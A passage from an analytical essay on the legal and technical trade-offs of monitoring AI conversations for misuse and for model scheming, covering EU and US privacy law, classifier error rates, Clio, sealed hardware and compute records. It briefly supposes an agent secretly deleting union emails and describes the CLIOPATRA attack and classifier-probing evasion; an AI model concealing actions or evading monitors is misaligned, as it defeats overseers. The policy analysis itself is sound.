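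Opponents would say that monitoring a model for scheming still threatens the privacy of its users and staff. The GDPR applies whatever the purpose of the search, and an email about chemotherapy is equally exposed whether the reader suspects the sender, the manager or the software. The records can also be used for other purposes later. Singapore's government told people that its Covid contact-tracing system would be used only to trace infections, then disclosed in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament later limited that use to serious crimes.

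Even with better software, a reviewer cannot tell whether an agent schemed without knowing what its user asked for. If the manager had told the agent to delete union messages and say nothing, the agent would have been obeying her, and the review that cleared it would also produce evidence that she interfered with the union. Because either the agent or the user could be responsible, any serious investigation of one is partly an investigation of the other.

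The opponents are right that the law applies. The supporters have the better argument about how the balance should come out, but only if the results are used solely to assess the model. The most important safeguard is therefore a rule that nobody may use the records against the user or the people who wrote to her. The scheming monitor should be separate from the misuse monitor and send it no flags. An employer should receive a report on what the agent did wrong, without the surrounding emails, and should not be allowed to discipline staff based on it. The provider should delete the record once a reviewer has cleared the agent, and an outside auditor should check that all this happens.

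A company can write most of these rules into its contracts, but it cannot promise to defy a court order or a legal duty to report. Only a legislature can limit those orders and duties. It could draw on EU law, which generally reserves cockpit voice recordings for air safety investigations but lets an authority release them if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Pilots accept having everything they say recorded partly because of that protection. A similar law for AI agents would probably need an exception for immediate threats to life, since few people would want a reviewer to ignore a murder plan found in a trace.

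A strict rule would sometimes protect people who do not deserve it. If the manager did order the deletion, the union representative might have a good legal claim and never learn of it. Germany has long accepted a similar drawback with its motorway tolls for lorries. The law forbids anyone to seize the toll data for other purposes, even in a murder investigation.

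## How much can be detected while seeing and keeping less?

Suppose, for illustration, that people hold one billion conversations a day with AI models and that 100 of them are dangerous. A scanner catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. A second automated check covers only the flagged conversations and keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags and 0.1 per cent of the false ones.

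| | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the scan | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.01% |
| After the second check | about 94 | about 1,000 | about 9% |

If a person needs five minutes to review each flag, the scan alone would require about 10,000 full-time reviewers, while the scan and second check together would require about a dozen. Adding the second check means missing five more dangerous conversations, but reviewers would read nearly a million fewer harmless ones.

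A court would care about that difference. In the airline case, the EU's Court of Justice tolerated a system in which at least five out of six matches were false. The imaginary system does somewhat worse after two stages, when about eleven in twelve flags are false. After one stage, 9,999 in 10,000 flags are false, and a provider that sent them all to reviewers would struggle to show that it had no less intrusive method. The second check doesn't address objections to the scan itself, because software still reads all one billion conversations.

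The figures assume that the two stages err independently, so that a harmless conversation the scanner wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to be wrongly flagged by the second check. But two models trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes. If the second check cleared only 90 per cent of the false flags, 100,000 would remain.

Real classifiers make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers with scores from a Claude model. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players who described their characters' weapons. The comparison exposed these errors, so a sufficiently different second check can remove some of them. But a network engineer's work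 may trigger a classifier every week, and European judges expect human reviewers to look for that kind of unfairness.

### Scanning during the conversation

A provider can keep much less by scanning messages as they arrive and deleting whatever it doesn't flag. A classifier scores the user's message and the model's draft answer. If both scores are low, the system sends the answer and discards the text and the scores. If either is high, it can block the answer and save the exchange for review.

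*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar for cloud companies that run models for their customers. The company would keep and inspect particular logs only when a highly precise classifier flagged a defined kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Where possible, it would also consider other evidence. For example, a flag that coincided with a sudden jump in computing use could justify opening the logs, unless the activity fit the known business of a customer whose identity the company had checked.

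Immediate deletion reduces the interference but doesn't remove it. In 2018 Germany's constitutional court held that police cameras that check number plates interfere with every driver's rights, even when a plate is not on a wanted list and the system deletes it within moments. In *Bridges* (2020), police in South Wales had used live facial recognition to scan crowds, and the system automatically deleted the facial data of people who were not on a watchlist. The English Court of Appeal found the scanning proportionate but still unlawful, mainly because the rules left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where. A law that made AI providers scan and delete would likewise need clear limits on what their classifiers could search for.

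### What short retention loses

A provider that deletes everything it doesn't flag cannot connect events that look harmless individually. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the company found the network only by comparing many accounts. It found another group because the members all used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play. It also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude. These cases involved spam, pornography and breach of contract, so they show that the method works but not how often it would catch someone planning an attack.

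Short retention also prevents a provider from rechecking old conversations. If engineers build a better classifier in March, they cannot run it on conversations from January that have already been deleted. Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police because it still had the record months later.

One compromise is to delete the text and keep a short label. For example, a user might ask on Monday how to find a former partner's address and on Thursday how to silence a door alarm. The provider could store the label "locating a person" against the account for 30 days, which is within the retention periods that several companies already publish, and save text only if a second worrying label appeared. The reviewer would then see Thursday's question but only the label for Monday's, and might not be able to tell a stalker from someone with a faulty alarm. A user who asked the two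 questions from different accounts would go undetected unless the provider linked the accounts through payment or device details, which would mean collecting more data about everybody.

### Summaries of what many people do

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations. It works in steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and notes features such as the topic, leaving out private details.
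2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.

An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with debugging, but not who they are. In tests on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, the system sorted 94 per cent into the right categories. An audit of its results from 5,000 real conversations found no group that revealed private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

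Summaries of this kind are poor at finding rare dangers. If 100 in a billion conversations were dangerous, a random sample of one million would contain none of them about nine times out of ten. If it did contain one, the minimum group size would hide it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

For safety work, Anthropic therefore uses a different version, which removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. This allowed the company to ban the spam network, though it says it does not ban anyone automatically on the basis of these groupings. A regulator should treat the safety version as ordinary monitoring of personal data with good access controls because, unlike the more private version, it can identify an offender.

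#### Can outsiders trust the summaries?

In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, its account of the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic admits that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. A government that relied on such figures to prove a scanning law necessary could easily overstate the danger.

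The same appendix describes a privacy test by specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify users from the summaries. They failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that planted conversations could make their own copy of Clio reveal what a particular person had said. They tested the attack on invented medical conversations. When they already knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system, because an outsider would not know when it was collecting a sample, and the planted conversations would have to survive random selection and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that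 an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know enough about a study to try. Anthropic's answer is persuasive for occasional studies with secret dates. It would be weaker for permanent monitoring of every conversation, because the attacker would no longer have to guess the date or survive the sampling.

### Review without names

When a person does have to read a flagged conversation, the provider can replace the user's name and account number with a code and keep the key elsewhere, so the reviewer sees only the text and the code. Nobody uses the key if the conversation is harmless, but a second employee uses it to look up the account if the conversation reveals a plan to kill someone.

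The leading judgment on whether such pseudonymised data fall outside data protection law is *EDPS v SRB* (2025), which arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

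*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling. The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. It also held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient without the key may have no realistic way to identify the author. But the agency held the key when it collected the comments, so it had to tell the commenters that Deloitte was a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

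A flagged conversation remains personal data for the AI provider, because the provider can always look up the account. Sending coded conversations to a review company would not change much. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), released for consultation in July, a contractor that processes data on a client's behalf must treat them as personal if the client can identify the people. In the Board's examples, this rule covers an agency that analyses a shop's customer records, but a research institute that receives coded hospital data and decides for itself how to study them may judge from its own position whether they are personal.

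Pseudonymised review is a useful safeguard because it limits how many people can connect a confession to a name. It works badly when the text itself identifies the user. A pharmacology student in Lyon who mentions her epilepsy, her supervisor and the title of her thesis is easy to find without the key that links pseudonyms to names. Looking up a name also takes time in an emergency, so the employee who holds the key has to be on duty at night.

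### Scanning inside sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains how a request reaches one. The user's device first requires proof of which code the machine is running and checks it against a record kept by a third party. The device then encrypts the request with a temporary key that Meta and WhatsApp cannot access, and the model processes the request inside the sealed area.

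Cryptographers have also developed ways to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concluded that sealed hardware was the only practical way to protect prompts sent to large models in the cloud.

A provider could run its misuse classifiers in the same sealed area and let only flagged conversations out. In the illustration above, both automated stages could run there, and about 1,100 of a billion daily conversations would leave the area. No provider appears to have published a trial of misuse scanning done this way, so its real error rates are unknown.

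The Council's lawyers objected to child abuse scanning partly because it would give messaging companies general access to private messages. A sealed scanner would largely answer that objection, because neither the company's staff nor the state could read an unflagged message. But the software would still process the meaning of everything people write.

A government could make a different argument under American law. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that police needed no suspicion to walk a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop. The Court reasoned that a sniff reveals only whether illegal drugs are present, and nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding those. A sealed scanner that reported only exact copies of known abuse images would be similar, but a classifier for dangerous conversations would also reveal lawful questions about bacteria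 and explosives, and in the illustration more than nine in ten of its final flags would be wrong.

Users also have to know what the scanner detects. If the provider publishes the classifier, independent experts can confirm that it detects only weapons plans, not criticism of the government. But attackers can then test prompts against their own copy until some get through. If the provider keeps the classifier secret, users must trust the company again, which sealed hardware was meant to make unnecessary. An independent auditor could inspect the secret code and publish its digital fingerprint, which users' devices could check. Users would then have to trust the auditor instead of the provider, which is probably an improvement.

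Researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors. Engineers also cannot see the unflagged conversations, so they will have trouble learning what the scanner misses.

### Scanning on the user's own device

A phone or laptop can also scan a message before sending it. The app compares files with a list of known material, or runs a small classifier on the text, and contacts the provider only if it finds something. An app that detects suicidal thoughts could even display the number of a crisis line without contacting anyone or leaving a record outside the device.

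Apple's experience is the best evidence of how people react when the app does report. In August 2021 the company announced that before uploading photos to iCloud, American iPhones would compare them with a list of known child abuse images. Staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches, and Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Security researchers objected that governments could demand that other images be added to the list. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

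Apple's threshold of 30 relied on the same assumption as the calculation at the start, that errors are unrelated and so rarely accumulate on one account. The technique would not transfer well to conversations. A crime novelist may have 30 conversations about poison, and a classifier could misread all of them for the same reason.

A classifier on a phone must also be small, and a determined user can study it, alter the app or switch to a different app. In the EU, scanning on the device will usually need the user's consent under the ePrivacy Directive. Compulsory scanning would not technically weaken encryption, because it checks messages before they are encrypted, but a court that followed *Podchasov* might decide that it exposes everyone's messages much as weakening encryption would.

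### Assistants the provider cannot read

Sealed hardware already lets providers offer AI assistants without being able to read the conversations. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to Meta AI in WhatsApp that works this way. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes it as the first mass-market product of its kind and calls the protection "architectural rather than contractual". A company can change a promise not to read chats, and a court can override it, but Meta cannot hand over text it never had.

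Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, created a smaller service called Confer. heise online's *Confer* explains that the user's keys stay on the device and the model runs in sealed hardware. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* adds that Confer is open source and that people with the right skills can check the code.

Such assistants can still refuse dangerous requests, because the model reads the prompt and can run filters alongside its answer. The provider can also see when an account connects and roughly how much it uses the service. But no person can review the conversations, and the provider cannot compare them across accounts or report threats made in them. OpenAI's staff could not have debated whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account if they had been unable to read its conversations. The provider also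 avoids most reporting duties, since these usually depend on what a company knows.

#### Could governments forbid them?

Instead of banning these assistants, a government could order companies to build a back door into them. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) makes a detailed constitutional argument against such orders in the United States. Lu writes about cloud companies that rent out computers, but much of the reasoning also applies to chatbots. American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, at least when it expresses ideas, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. A company that advertises privacy would contradict its own message if it were forced to write software that defeats it. Lu thinks an order to build a back door into every customer's data would fail the strictest constitutional test, because it would expose vast amounts of data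 unrelated to any crime while criminals used other tools.

Courts have not settled whether an order to change encryption software compels speech. Apple raised that objection in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring it to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before a court could decide. Some scholars argue that such an order compels no speech because encryption software simply performs a function, like a lock. Congress has also required telephone carriers since 1994 to build networks that police can tap with a court order, although that law does not make carriers decrypt messages when they lack the key.

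Lu's argument is weaker against a ban, because a company can obey a ban without writing any code. Judges might treat the ban as a product regulation that affects speech only incidentally, and apply a more lenient test. The Supreme Court used such a test in January 2025 when it upheld the law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress would still have to explain why it needed to outlaw private conversations with every model instead of only the most capable ones.

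European judges would ask much the same question as part of the necessity test. It would be less intrusive than a ban for a government to require the provider to run effective filters inside the sealed hardware and let independent experts test them. The government could also keep the most dangerous capabilities out of the private mode. A blanket ban would therefore probably fail in the EU, while a rule limited to models that could give real help with mass-casualty weapons would have a better chance. Neither measure would stop someone from running an open model on a private computer.

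Governments can sometimes get what they want without a ban. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its most secure form of cloud backup, after press reports that the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access. A company with a less profitable product might withdraw from a country even sooner.

### Identity checks and computing records

Cloud companies' checks on who rents their machines and how much computing each customer uses reveal less about what people think and write than any of the other options.

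The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind on 29 January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to tell the government when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. According to Lu, a report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses.

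The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump issued the first at the end of his first term, and it called for identity checks. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the reports on training. Those reports lost their main support when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The older order still supported the identity checks, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

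#### What the records show

Computing records can show that a customer used thousands of chips for three months, which suggests that it trained a large model, but they do not show what the model is for. A customer can also hide behind a shell company or stolen identity papers, or split one project among several accounts so that none looks unusual.

The records will become less informative as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At the slowest rate, a project that needs 27,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years if the training time stayed the same, and at the fastest rate one chip would be enough. Any reporting threshold would have to fall just as quickly, and would soon cover ordinary businesses and universities.

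Even now, the records are more informative about people who build models than about people who misuse them. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone who asks an existing model about a pathogen would leave almost no trace in a cloud company's bills. Goemans and colleagues think detection is more promising for tasks that need a lot of computing while the model runs, such as searching software for flaws, but they doubt that such use would stand out from customers' other activity.

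#### The legal limits

Courts are most likely to allow this option. The EU's Court of Justice already lets member states require companies to keep basic identity details to fight any crime. Lu expects US courts to leave names, payment details and computing totals unprotected, like the telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. The First Amendment should not prevent the government from requiring companies to report these facts, because companies already collect them and nobody disputes them. A duty to judge whether a customer's model "could" help hackers would be legally riskier, because the company would have to give an opinion about something it usually cannot see.

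Lu considers the Fourth Amendment a serious obstacle once the government wants the customer's data or model. The large cloud companies do not appear to inspect what their customers train, and they sell sealed computing that prevents them from doing so. If a statute required these inspections, courts would probably treat them as the government's own searches. Customers who encrypt their data have also taken steps to keep it private, much like someone who locks a briefcase.

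In 2001, the law professor Orin Kerr argued that encryption is less like a lock than like a letter in a foreign language, which the police may read if they can work out what it means. Critics reply that anyone can learn a language, whereas a key is meant to keep everyone else out. The dispute matters less now because the Supreme Court, in *Chatrie*, decided after Lu's article, protected location data that Google could read. A customer whose encryption kept Google from reading the data would have an even stronger claim.

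The same judgment could also weaken Lu's assumption that the government can freely obtain usage records. A minute-by-minute log of a small company's activity might show when its founder works, sleeps and travels, while a monthly total reveals little about anyone, so the government would face less legal risk if it asked only for totals. Lu suggests that chips could eventually measure and report the amount and location of computing themselves, so that the cloud company would not have to look at the customer's work.
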